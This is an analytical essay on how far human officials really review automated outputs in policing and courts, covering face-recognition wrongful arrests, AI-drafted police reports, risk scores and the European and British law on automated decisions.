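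David Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that detains migrants for deportation, comes closer to measuring how much software recommendations influence officers. According to Albright's account of the study, the rate at which officers released people fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release from its software, even though officers formally kept the decision. But the agency changed the underlying risk predictions at the same time, so Albright warns that the two effects can't be separated.

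Officers are likely to defer to risk scores more than judges are. A sergeant can discipline an officer for disagreeing with a score, but judges are independent and their managers can't discipline them for it. Judges also often hear from both sides and have to give reasons that a higher court may read, while an officer may settle a risk level alone, at the end of a shift, without the person concerned knowing that it exists. An officer who keeps VioGén's proposed level can also blame the software if the woman's partner later attacks her, much as Kentucky's judges could blame the legislature.

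The American evidence suggests that some of these differences matter less than they seem to. Judges in Utah heard no argument, and judges in Kentucky decided within minutes by telephone and could reject a recommendation with a word or two. Both groups still departed from the recommendations very often. Officials who lack time may rely on the shortcut they trust most. For a judge who has set bail for 20 years, that is probably the amount she usually sets for the charge, and considering the score interrupts her routine. An officer who learned to assess domestic violence by filling in the software's questions has no older habit to use instead.

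If this is right, having worked without the tool does more than a hearing to keep officials from simply following it, and fewer officials will have that experience as the current ones retire. This is only a guess from a handful of studies, and no one appears to have run a trial like Dane County's with police officers. Such a trial wouldn't have to withhold protection from anyone. Officers could record their own risk level in every case before seeing the software's, and the force could give each woman the higher of the two. Researchers could then count how often officers changed their minds.

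## Face matches and AI-written case papers

Face matches and AI-written police reports become part of the case file, so every later official works from them. Risk scores come later, when a bail judge already has a charge and a police file to weigh them against. The evidence on face matches comes mostly from lawsuits and newspaper investigations of wrongful arrests. A randomized trial of AI-written police reports measured how long they took to write but didn't test their accuracy.

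### How a watch theft led to Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and daughters, for stealing watches. He had nothing to do with the theft but spent about 30 hours in jail. His case is the first known wrongful arrest in the United States to follow a faulty face match, and his lawsuit against the city produced an unusually full record of it.

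The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, represented Williams, and much of the detail comes from its *First Amended Complaint* (2023). Those allegations never went to trial because Detroit settled in 2024. The account of the face search is better supported, because *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) reconstructs it from police records and sworn testimony, though Williams's lawyers were paying King.

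The thief spent two minutes in a Shinola shop in October 2018 and left with five watches. The cameras filmed him from above, and the brim of his baseball cap shaded his face. A salesperson talked to him face to face for about 25 seconds. Williams alleges that Detroit police then did nothing for five months, until a detective asked for a face search in March 2019.

The Michigan State Police ran the search. An analyst picked one of three stills and cropped it, and two algorithms compared it with about 49 million photos, including driving licence and arrest photos. Each algorithm always returned either 243 candidates or none, and this time both returned 243. An expired licence photo of Williams was ninth on one list, and he wasn't on the other. Neither list included his current licence photo, which was also in the database. A third search, in an FBI system, returned no candidates.

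The software had produced 486 pictures, and the analyst chose the one of Williams. She recorded the quality of the still as "poor" and noted that the thief's hairline, ears, eyebrows and chin were not visible. She later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern", according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Her supervisor approved the match four minutes after receiving it.

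The state police sent Detroit a report with a warning in capital letters that the match was only a lead, not probable cause to arrest. The report left out the other candidates and the similarity score, and Williams alleges that Detroit's detectives asked for neither. They had only one man's photograph, and they could not tell from the report that he had ranked ninth or that the second algorithm had missed him.

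### From the match to the warrant

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. According to the complaint, he tried to show photographs to the shop's staff, but the company didn't want to make them appear in court. He turned instead to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video the police had watched.

On 30 July the contractor picked Williams from photographs of six men. She had brought a still of the thief to compare them with. Williams alleges that a detective had already told her about the face match, and that Bussa stood a few feet away while she chose.

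Bussa wrote his warrant request the same day. He reported that face recognition "came back with a hit" and that the contractor had identified Williams. He allegedly didn't mention that she wasn't an eyewitness or that the image was poor. A sergeant from the timekeeping office, with no investigative experience, approved the request. The prosecutor's office authorised it on 24 August, and a magistrate received it the next day and issued the warrant. Bussa hadn't sent the video to either of them.

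Williams was nowhere near the shop during the theft. He says in the complaint that he was driving home from work, while The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Led to Wrongful Arrests. So Detroit Is Making Changes* (2024) reports that he was at his desk. Either way, a few questions about where he had been might have cleared him. Four days after the arrest, the detective on the case decided that Williams wasn't the man in the video. Kym Worthy, the county prosecutor, apologised for her office's part and said the case "should not have been issued based on the DPD investigation", according to PBS.

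### Why the line-up added almost nothing

A line-up is useful when the police suspect someone for a reason other than his looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a witness to a shop theft picks the thief 60% of the time when he is in the line-up. The police instead put in an innocent man because his car was near the shop. He looks no more like the thief than the other five men do, and the witness picks him 10% of the time. The witness is then six times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one.

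Now suppose the police found the innocent man by searching millions of photographs for the faces most like the thief's. He may well look more like the thief than anyone else in the line-up, so the witness picks him 50% of the time. A guilty suspect is now only 1.2 times as likely to be picked as an innocent one. A detective who began 50% sure of the suspect's guilt should be 86% sure if the witness picks him in the first line-up, but only 55% sure if the witness picks him in the second.

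Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told The Washington Post that face recognition software may find someone who looks so much like the culprit that many people couldn't tell them apart. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said. The ACLU (2024) calls a line-up that includes such a match "rigged".

The line-up in the Williams case was even weaker, because the contractor had never seen the thief in person and so had no memory to test. She compared a blurred video still with a licence photo, as the software and the state analyst had. The warrant request presented these comparisons as two pieces of evidence, a hit and an identification, but both relied on the same video, so neither could corroborate the other.

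An analyst, two supervisors, a detective, a prosecutor's office and a magistrate all had a chance to stop the arrest. The report included an instruction in capitals to investigate further, so supporters of the reserved decision can fairly say that these people broke the rules. James White, Detroit's police chief, blamed "human error" for the city's wrongful arrests. But the instruction didn't define further investigation, and a detective could believe that a line-up was enough. The settlement has since banned line-ups based only on a face match.

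### Arrests in other cities

Reporters at The Washington Post looked for the same failure elsewhere. They identified 75 US police departments that use face recognition, and 40 shared records of cases that had led to arrests. The records from 17 departments were not detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies, and one officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

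The newspaper also counted eight wrongful arrests, including two previously unreported ones. Police near St. Louis arrested one of the eight, Christopher Gatlin, for the beating of a security guard on a train platform. The software had searched for a match to a face half hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. The guard, who had a brain injury, told officers he remembered very little. He first pointed to another man's photograph, and a detective then encouraged him to imagine the men in stocking caps until he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge threw out the identification in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

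The software correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a video from a Miami bank, but he was there to cash a legitimate cheque for $1,500. The bank's investigator had sent the police the wrong clip. A more accurate algorithm would have made no difference, but checking the time of the transaction would have revealed the mistake.

Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames the police rather than the technology. This fits Vernau's case well but the Williams case less well, because a system that returns 243 faces for a poor image, however weak the resemblance, makes it easy to pick the wrong person. Better system settings would have helped Williams, and a few basic inquiries would have helped both men.

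The ACLU now counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face matches, at least seven of them after line-ups that the match had tainted. It has happened in Britain too, with the arrest of Alvi Choudhury in Southampton.

### What the known cases can't show

These cases show how a match can lead to an arrest when nobody looks for independent evidence, but not how often this happens. The Post's figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments, so one that made a single uncorroborated arrest counts the same as one that makes them every week. It also covers only departments that keep and release detailed records, and these may be more careful than the rest. Nor does it measure wrongful arrests, since people arrested without corroboration are sometimes guilty.

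Detroit keeps better records than most police departments, but its figures don't give an error rate because the department recorded only whether a face search produced a lead, not whether the lead was right. The New York Times reports that Detroit police averaged more than 100 face searches a year, and about half produced a possible match. If that held from 2017 to 2023, there were over 300 leads, of which three, or at most one in 100, are known to have ended in wrongful arrests. The rate per arrest would be higher, since many leads presumably never led to an arrest, and nobody knows how many mistakes remain undiscovered. The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) requires an audit of past arrests and warrants that followed face matches, which could supply some of the missing numbers.

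Mistakes also stay hidden because defendants often don't know about the search. The police complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified". When officers leave face recognition out of a warrant request, the magistrate can't ask about it. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who do this are hiding the unreliable step in the investigation.

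### When the match outranks the documents

Detroit's officers were told not to treat a match as proof, but US immigration officers may have been told to do so. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which lets an officer point the camera at someone's face and see a name, date of birth, nationality and immigration status. The app draws on more than 200 million images in government databases, according to Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*. 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE's New Facial Recognition App* reports that the app relies on a system normally used to check people entering or leaving the country.

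Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, says ICE officials told the committee that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He says they added that an officer can disregard proof of citizenship, even a birth certificate, when the app labels someone a foreigner (quoted in Common Dreams). The ACLU included the qualifier "if true" when it criticized the practice.

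Testimony from a border official, obtained by 404 Media, gives reason to doubt that the app is definitive. The official said it had returned two different names for one detained woman in Oregon, both of them wrong. One failure isn't enough to estimate an error rate. But a birth certificate is independent evidence that could reveal such an error, and an officer who is allowed to disregard it has little reason to look at it. If Thompson's account is right, the instructions make the human review nominal, even for an officer with plenty of time and a full set of documents.

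In January 2026 Thompson introduced a bill to stop the Department of Homeland Security from using such apps away from ports of entry, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE's use of mobile facial recognition*.

### How Draft One writes a police report

An officer can check a face match against other evidence. With an AI-written report, it is harder to say what the other evidence is, because the officer's own memory is supposed to be part of it.

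Draft One, the best-known tool of this kind, comes from Axon, which also makes police body cameras. The officer chooses a recording and enters the type of incident, how serious it was and whether there was an arrest. Software transcribes the audio, and a language model from OpenAI turns the transcript into a first-person report. The officer then fills in the blanks left by the system, edits the text and swears it is accurate.

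Matt Gilmore, a police sergeant in Oklahoma City, used AI to draft a report after he and his dog had searched for suspects for nearly an hour. Writing such a report would normally take him 30 to 45 minutes, according to the Associated Press (2024).

Draft One works only from sound. If a man silently reaches towards his pocket and no one mentions it, the transcript omits it. Officers can fill this gap by talking more, and trainers in one department taught them to describe their actions aloud for the camera. The tool can therefore change how officers behave at the scene as well as how they write reports.

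*Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) describes an optional safeguard that inserts absurd sentences into the AI's draft, such as one about a flying squirrel, to catch officers who sign without reading. The chief executive of Axon, which makes the system, conceded that most agencies said they wouldn't use the safeguard. Axon also excluded arrests and felonies from AI drafting by default, but its executives said that departments were rapidly turning those limits off. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the technology, but these admissions come from Axon.

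Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) says there is no way to know how many American police departments use such tools.

### Did it save any time?

Axon advertised Draft One with a claim from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that the tool cut the time they spent on reports by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that this number came from officers' own estimates.

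In *No Man's Hand* (2024), Adams, Barter and colleagues tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. For each of 755 reports, they measured the time between the officer opening and submitting it.

The time taken per report did not differ significantly between officers with Draft One and those without it. The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes, but it was very imprecise, with a standard error of 40, because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. Without the longest 5% of reports, officers with Draft One took about three minutes longer than the others, with a standard error of 3.5. This makes an average saving of more than about four minutes unlikely for ordinary reports, which took the other officers 47 minutes. A saving of 82% would have been nearly 39 minutes.

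The result covers one department and an early version of the tool. Adams and colleagues suggest that writing the narrative is only part of the work, since officers also have to enter details of every person and piece of property. Another explanation is that officers spent the time correcting the drafts. According to Techdirt, they removed irrelevant material, fixed inaccuracies and added facts the system had missed.

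If so, the disappointing result is partly good news. An officer who signs a draft without reading it would finish quickly, so the lack of a time saving suggests that many of Manchester's officers did edit their drafts. A department therefore can't easily have both the advertised time saving and a careful check. A manager who sees reports getting much faster should ask whether officers are still checking the drafts.

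Most of the officers still believed that Draft One was faster. This is a reason to be wary of surveys like the one in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), run by the developers of a different tool, in which officers said the tool saved them 22 minutes per report.

### Can officers find the mistakes?

Officers can edit a draft report without noticing its errors. In an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers gave experienced officers prewritten reports with invented details, missing facts and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, whose author organised the project, warns that this was a university exercise and that no one had trained the officers to edit AI-written text.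 The officers also seem to have had no memory of the incidents, unlike an officer who was there.

Some mistakes in AI-written police reports are easy to spot, such as a Utah draft that reportedly described an officer turning into a frog because a film was playing in the background. In a subtler case from a university project, researchers told the software that an assault victim hadn't gone to a medical facility, without giving a reason, and it wrote that the victim had refused to go. A defence lawyer could use this small change to suggest that the injuries were minor.

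Supervisors may not catch these errors either. In a later study, 92 senior officers reviewed 80 reports, 20 of which officers had written with Draft One. They did no better than a coin flip at identifying the AI-assisted reports. According to the ACLU, they rated those reports lower for accuracy. But they rated five qualities, and a difference of that size on one of them could easily be chance (p = .038). The ratings also reflect how accurate the reports seemed, not how well they matched the incidents.

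Omissions are the hardest errors to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), discussing AI-drafted legal documents, points out that a reader can check an invented citation against the record, but nothing in a text shows what it leaves out. The only way to find an omission is to redo the work. An officer who remembers the incident is better placed than most readers to notice one, provided the draft hasn't changed that memory.

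### What a draft does to memory

Stanley argues that it may. Body-camera footage and an officer's memory are two separate pieces of evidence, and they can contradict each other. If the report is a summary of the footage that the officer has read and approved, the footage is the only independent evidence left. A court that hears the officer confirm the report may make the same mistake as in the Williams line-up and think that two sources agree.

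In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report of it, which contained false details for some of them. The false details made their memory of the incident significantly worse. Actively looking for errors, or watching the body-camera footage, removed most of the effect. In a later conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the team described this protection as partial. The effect on officers may be smaller or larger, because being at an incident is different from reading about it.

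Officers' memories also need correcting. *Law and (rec)order* describes a small study in which 11 officers wrote statements after a training exercise, then watched their own footage and removed some of their errors. Officers should therefore not be kept away from recordings altogether, but it matters more that they write their own account first. *Writing Alone or Together* describes an experiment in which officers wrote their own reports, then talked to colleagues and could make changes. None of them adopted the errors they heard from colleagues. Those errors came from people rather than AI, but an officer who has already written an account would probably also notice more easily when an AI draft contradicts it.

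An officer who writes an account before reading the AI draft has already done the work the draft was supposed to save. Stanley suggests that the officer instead dictate what happened and have software tidy up the transcript. The department would keep the recording, and the account would still come from the officer.

Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official account of an incident and influences decisions on probable cause, detention and plea bargains. In a minor case that ends in a plea, nobody may compare the report with the footage.

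### Invented facts in British police work

In 2025, West Midlands Police were preparing material on whether to ban supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match at Aston Villa. They used information from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match that had never taken place (computing lecturer Simon Thorne, in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*).

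The force's chief constable first told MPs that the mistake came from a Google search, and corrected this in January 2026. Because his first account was wrong about whether AI was involved, nobody outside the force could have known to ask what the software had produced. The error was also easy to check, since football clubs publish their fixtures. An officer could have found it in a few minutes, so this is a poor example of an official who lacked the means to disagree.

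The Derbyshire case is more serious, but the claims are still allegations. A detective there has been suspended and is under criminal investigation over claims that AI was used to create evidential material. The detective allegedly told a chatbot to write case papers in ways intended to influence charging decisions. The authorities are reviewing several rape convictions. No charges had been brought over the alleged AI use when Thorne wrote about the case.

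If the allegations are true, the detective used the software to make a chosen result look better supported, rather than deferring to its output. The prosecutor, who had to rely on the papers, would then have been the official without a real decision to make. Requiring a human to approve AI-written text doesn't protect against this, because the person approving the text is the one misusing the software.

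In 2026, Alex Murray, who heads the national policing centre Police.AI, asked forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported that his unit had found officers using commercial tools to turn police documents into court files. Murray still supports using AI to search hours of street video for a suspect, or to find child abuse material online.

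Murray's distinction makes sense for errors that AI adds. If software flags a suspect in a video at 3.15, an officer can watch that moment to check. A false sentence in a witness statement can't be traced to its source in the same way unless someone keeps a record of where it came from. But the distinction doesn't address the moments that a video search misses.

The pause is also narrower than it may sound, because Police.AI is itself developing tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. Thorne argues that someone must check every important claim in such papers against the original evidence, which takes more than reading the text and finding it reasonable. Thorne accepts that this will use up some of the time saved.

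### Judges and draft judgments

Judges have also issued AI-written text that nobody had checked. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers found serious errors in them. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit against a drug company misquoted earlier cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes in education named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

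Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the text went out before it had been through the usual review.

By the judges' own accounts, the normal checks never took place, so neither case shows a judge deferring to an AI draft. The rule that a human decides was in force, but a clerical failure was enough to bypass it. The errors came out quickly because the orders were public and the losing side's lawyers had good reason to read them closely. A draft police report in a shoplifting case gets much less scrutiny. The lawyers found errors that a reader can find, such as a false quotation, but a relevant precedent that the software had ignored would have been harder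 to spot.

Other courts have built drafting tools. The local court in Frankfurt, which receives thousands of claims from airline passengers over delayed flights, has tested one called Frauke for these cases. The software extracts details such as the flight and the length of the delay from the parties' documents, and it suggests passages from the court's earlier judgments. The judge chooses which to use. Because people wrote those passages, the tool is less likely to invent a precedent. A judge can also check a flight number against the file in seconds.

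Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, went further in 2023 when it announced a system to draft judgments for two crimes, drunk driving and helping fraudsters (for example, by handing over a bank account). These cases are numerous and often alike, but a conviction for helping fraudsters can depend on what the defendant knew when he gave someone his bank details, which may differ between two defendants whose files are nearly identical.

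While writing the reasons for a conviction, a judge sometimes discovers that the evidence doesn't support them. If she starts from a finished draft, she can discover this only by going back to the evidence, and the draft gives her no particular reason to.

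## When the law treats a human-signed decision as automated or invalid

An official's signature does not always protect a decision from legal challenge. Data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and an organisation can't avoid the restrictions by having a person approve those decisions as a formality. Public law requires officials to use their discretion themselves. Criminal procedure in England also requires a constable who arrests someone to personally suspect that person. The three sets of rules differ in who bears the burden of proof, and someone who wins a challenge under any of them can still get very little.

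Suppose the police handle the Reading robbery more hastily. An operator picks Mark Dolan's photograph from the face search, and the system sends it to Constable Hannah Price, along with the still from the shop and an arrest form that software has already filled in. Price has 30 such forms to clear before her shift ends. She approves Dolan's 40 seconds after opening it and arrests him at home that evening, without checking the roadside cameras or talking to the neighbours. Dolan spends nine hours in custody before his employer confirms that he was at work in Slough.

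### Data protection and the token human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the article is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected never objects.

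Automated decisions in police work on crime fall under Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR. Article 11 leaves out the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent. A police force may let software decide alone only if a law authorises this and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. The article also requires extra protection for sensitive data, which includes facial data that the police use to identify someone.

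Under guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to define real involvement in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on Articles 22 and 11. It sets no minimum time for a review, because the right amount depends on the decision. For example, a reviewer may need only seconds to see that a misplaced comma made an ordinary payment look suspicious.

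The document expects reviewers to be able to consider relevant facts that the software left out. They should understand roughly how the software reaches its results, and the organisation should ask whether they could make the decision without it. They also need authority they can use in practice. In one example, a manager sees at once that software has blamed the wrong employee for poor work, but nobody has told her how to correct the system.

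By these tests, the lack of other information was a bigger weakness in Price's review than the 40 seconds she spent on it. She could compare two faces in that time, but she had only the photographs on her screen, and even in an hour she could not have learned from them that Dolan was in Slough.

The police can reasonably point out that two people took part, because a trained operator had already chosen Dolan's photograph. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that several people may share a review. Dolan's lawyer would reply that the operator decided only whether two faces matched. Price was the first person who had to decide whether to arrest him, and the form was already filled in when it reached her.

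In 2025 an Austrian court found that an organisation's decision was not solely automated. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, lists the safeguards that helped persuade the court. The organisation had trained its advisers to make independent assessments, and they routinely examined the results and discussed them with the people concerned. It also kept records and offered an independent review. Price's force could show few of these safeguards.

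### When the score is already the decision

In the same 2023 case, better known as SCHUFA after a German credit agency, the CJEU rejected a version of the usual defence of risk scores, which is that somebody else makes the decision.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined the method, but it treated the details as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

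The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU therefore held that the score played a "determining role", and that calculating it was itself an automated decision. The judges worried that if only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not have the information.

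The court considered how strongly bank staff drew on the score, not how long they looked at each application. The main evidence was how often a low score led to a refusal. This rule is easier to apply than one about what staff were thinking, but it can't distinguish careful review of an accurate score from rubber-stamping.

There is a good case for applying the ruling to the police, because Article 11 uses almost the same words as Article 22 and police work often has the same gap. In the Robert Williams case, the Michigan State Police sent Detroit's detectives his photograph without the other candidates, so the detectives could not have explained the match to him. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection regulator read SCHUFA broadly, comparing credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

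But the ruling depends on its facts. A bank can refuse a loan on a low score alone, whereas a rule that treats a match only as a lead requires an officer to investigate further. If officers follow that rule, the match doesn't determine the arrest. Dolan would need figures showing that his local force arrests nearly everyone it receives a match for, but British forces keep poor records of their searches. Another difficulty is that an operator chooses the match from a list, whereas no person at SCHUFA chose OQ's score.

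Risk scores are closer to the credit score, but many would still fall outside the ruling. The bail score in Dane County, Wisconsin, changed few decisions, so it hardly played a determining role. The Catalan prison tool RisCanvi is more likely to be covered, since staff reportedly change few of its ratings. But a prisoner would still have to show how often the parole decision follows the rating, which is different from how often staff change it.

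The ruling also helps Dolan less if the same police force runs the search and makes the arrest. The force then has all the information, and it can't say that another organisation made the decision. The remaining question is whether Price's involvement was real.

### What the EU demands for airline passengers

The Court of Justice has said more about human review in a case that did concern crime. Under an EU directive, airlines send passenger records to each country's national unit, which compares them with police databases and with criteria for suspicious travel. A person must review every positive match individually before the authorities act on it. A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the system, and in June 2022 the court upheld it only by interpreting it narrowly (case C-817/19).

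In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected at least five of every six people whom the automated comparison had flagged, so they clearly weren't approving everything. That doesn't prove that they rejected the right people.

The court held that countries must give reviewers clear and precise rules. Reviewers need objective criteria for deciding whether a match identifies someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and for checking that the software's results aren't discriminatory. They must document their work. If a reviewer's result differs from the software's, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's where appropriate.

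The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review. One reason was that it may be impossible to know why such a program flagged a passenger. The reviewer could then examine only the result, and the passenger could not challenge it effectively.

Price would fail this standard because her force gave her a button to press but no criteria for when to press it. But the ruling interprets the passenger directive, which expressly requires individual review and covers huge numbers of people who are not suspected of anything. A court could use the ruling to interpret Article 11, but it would have to go further to impose the same duties on every face search. The ruling is still a better guide for police than SCHUFA, because it explains what the reviewer has to do, whereas SCHUFA mainly explains when a score counts as a decision.

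### The British rules since February 2026

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and newer EU rulings no longer bind its courts. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved UK law further from EU law. The Act's rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

Outside law enforcement, the old prohibition now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. For other significant decisions, an organisation can generally let software decide alone on any suitable legal basis, including a public task. It must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and enable them to get a human to intervene.

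Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Shoosmiths points out that ministers can also make regulations on which activities fall inside or outside the definition. With Parliament's approval, a government could therefore declare a certain kind of quick check meaningful, whatever the evidence about how officials carry it out.

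Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 sets separate rules for police work on crime, and the 2025 Act changed them in much the same way. Before that, a police force could not let software alone make a significant decision unless a law required or authorised it. Now it can in many cases, with safeguards for the person affected. The force may withhold some of these safeguards, for example to avoid harming an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

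The relaxation doesn't extend to face matches, because biometric data used to identify someone is sensitive. A significant decision that relies on such data still needs explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the automated decision. Section 24 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act probably doesn't qualify, since it gives the power of arrest to a constable. If Price's approval was not meaningful, Dolan's arrest probably broke the rule.

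For other tools, the change weakens one reason to pretend that a human made the decision. Shoosmiths notes that the old prohibition encouraged organisations to involve a human before the decision. A force whose risk score uses no sensitive data can now admit that software made the decision and offer a human review afterwards. But the change doesn't let software make decisions that other laws give to a person, such as a custody officer's decision to detain a suspect.

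### What a data protection claim is worth

Dolan has an advantage in theory, because the organisation that handles the data must be able to show that it complied with the law. The force would have to show what Price did and why it was meaningful. A general policy that officers review all matches should not be enough.

In practice, people rarely get a human-signed decision treated as automated or invalid. In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) call Article 22 of the GDPR an unenforceable "second-class right". Its 1995 predecessor had the same problem. Organisations must give people meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision. But if an organisation says that a human took part, the person has no specific right under the GDPR to find out what that human did. A token review can therefore prevent the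 person from getting the information that would show it was token.

Courts can also rule against a system without deciding whether its decisions are automated. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefits and tax fraud, because it violated the right to private life. As Lazcoz and de Hert explain, the court gave no opinion on whether SyRI made automated decisions within the meaning of the GDPR. The ruling is therefore not a useful precedent on human review.

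If Dolan proves a breach, he can complain to the regulator and claim compensation for the harm it caused, including distress. Regulators can order changes or impose fines. In 2021 the Italian regulator fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because Foodinho lacked the safeguards required for its automated decisions about riders. These remedies don't cancel an arrest, and a breach of Article 11 or the British rules doesn't automatically exclude evidence from a trial. Each country's criminal procedure determines whether the evidence is excluded.

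### Officials who let someone else decide

According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025), the UK has no specific legal framework for the state's use of automated decisions, and it is unclear whether ordinary public law is adequate. People who object to such decisions have to rely largely on judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully.

Public law has long dealt with officials who hand their decisions to others. In 1970 a court quashed a housing minister's refusal of permission to dig for gravel, which he had based on the agriculture minister's objection. The housing minister was entitled to take advice, but his policy was to refuse permission unless the agriculture minister was content, so he had let someone else decide.

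A related rule forbids officials to *fetter* their discretion by following a policy so rigidly that they ignore the individual case. The leading case concerned a ministry that refused grants for any item costing less than £25. The House of Lords accepted the policy because officials were prepared to listen to an applicant with something new to say. By the same reasoning, a police force could tell constables to prioritise strong matches, but it could not require an arrest whenever the similarity score passes a threshold.

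In *AI and Public Law*, a November lecture to government lawyers, Lord Sales (2025) applied these rules to software. Permission to delegate a decision to another person does not necessarily include permission to delegate it to a machine. He thinks a system that only assists an "active" human decision-taker may not raise a significant problem of legal power. Much then depends on how active the human was.

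In his view, an official could lawfully use an automated system if they can show that their oversight was more than a token gesture, that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they considered all the relevant data. Data protection regulators apply nearly the same test. A force that fails one test will probably fail the other, although the legal consequences differ.

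Sales also warns that officials who use an output for a purpose it wasn't designed for may be taking an irrelevant fact into account. This would have been a natural objection to the COMPAS score in *Loomis*, which came from a tool designed for managing offenders, not sentencing them. English courts also tend to distrust reasons that officials first give after their decision is challenged, so a judge's later statement that a score had made no difference might count for less in England than it did in Wisconsin.

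### Proving it in judicial review

The person who brings a judicial review normally has to show that the official acted unlawfully, which is difficult when the evidence is in the authority's computers. Judges in these cases rarely hear witnesses or order the authority to hand over documents. They rely instead on the authority's duty of candour, which requires it to explain the relevant facts fully and honestly, even when they harm its case.

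To make challenges to automated systems fairer, Sales proposes that the duty of candour apply before a claim begins, because otherwise the claimant may not know enough to start one. He also suggests that if there are signs of a systemic problem, courts could require the authority to explain how the system works and what results it produces. He would allow more exceptions to the usual three-month time limit. Sales is a senior judge, but he made these proposals in a lecture, so a claimant can't yet rely on them as law.

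A claimant who wins can ask the court to quash the decision, but the court may refuse. A statute usually requires it to refuse if the result would very probably have been much the same without the error. An official who signs a correct output without thinking could therefore act unlawfully with no practical consequences.

Courts face a further difficulty when thousands of people have received decisions from the same system. Sales notes that judges have insisted the law must be obeyed even if chaos follows, but that it is hard to find a case where they made an order they expected to cause it. He suggests orders that do justice to the claimant while giving the authority time to repair an expensive and generally effective system. That is sensible for a faulty grant system, but less comforting for people in custody, who may have to stay there during the repair.

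Quashing the decision would do little for Dolan, because the police have already let him go. A judge could declare that Price had surrendered her discretion, but an ordinary civil claim for damages would help him more.

### Does a decision need a thought?

If Price approved the form without forming any view, it isn't obvious that she made a decision at all. The Federal Court of Australia considered a similar question in 2018 in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, where a tax official had sent a computer-generated letter without reading it.

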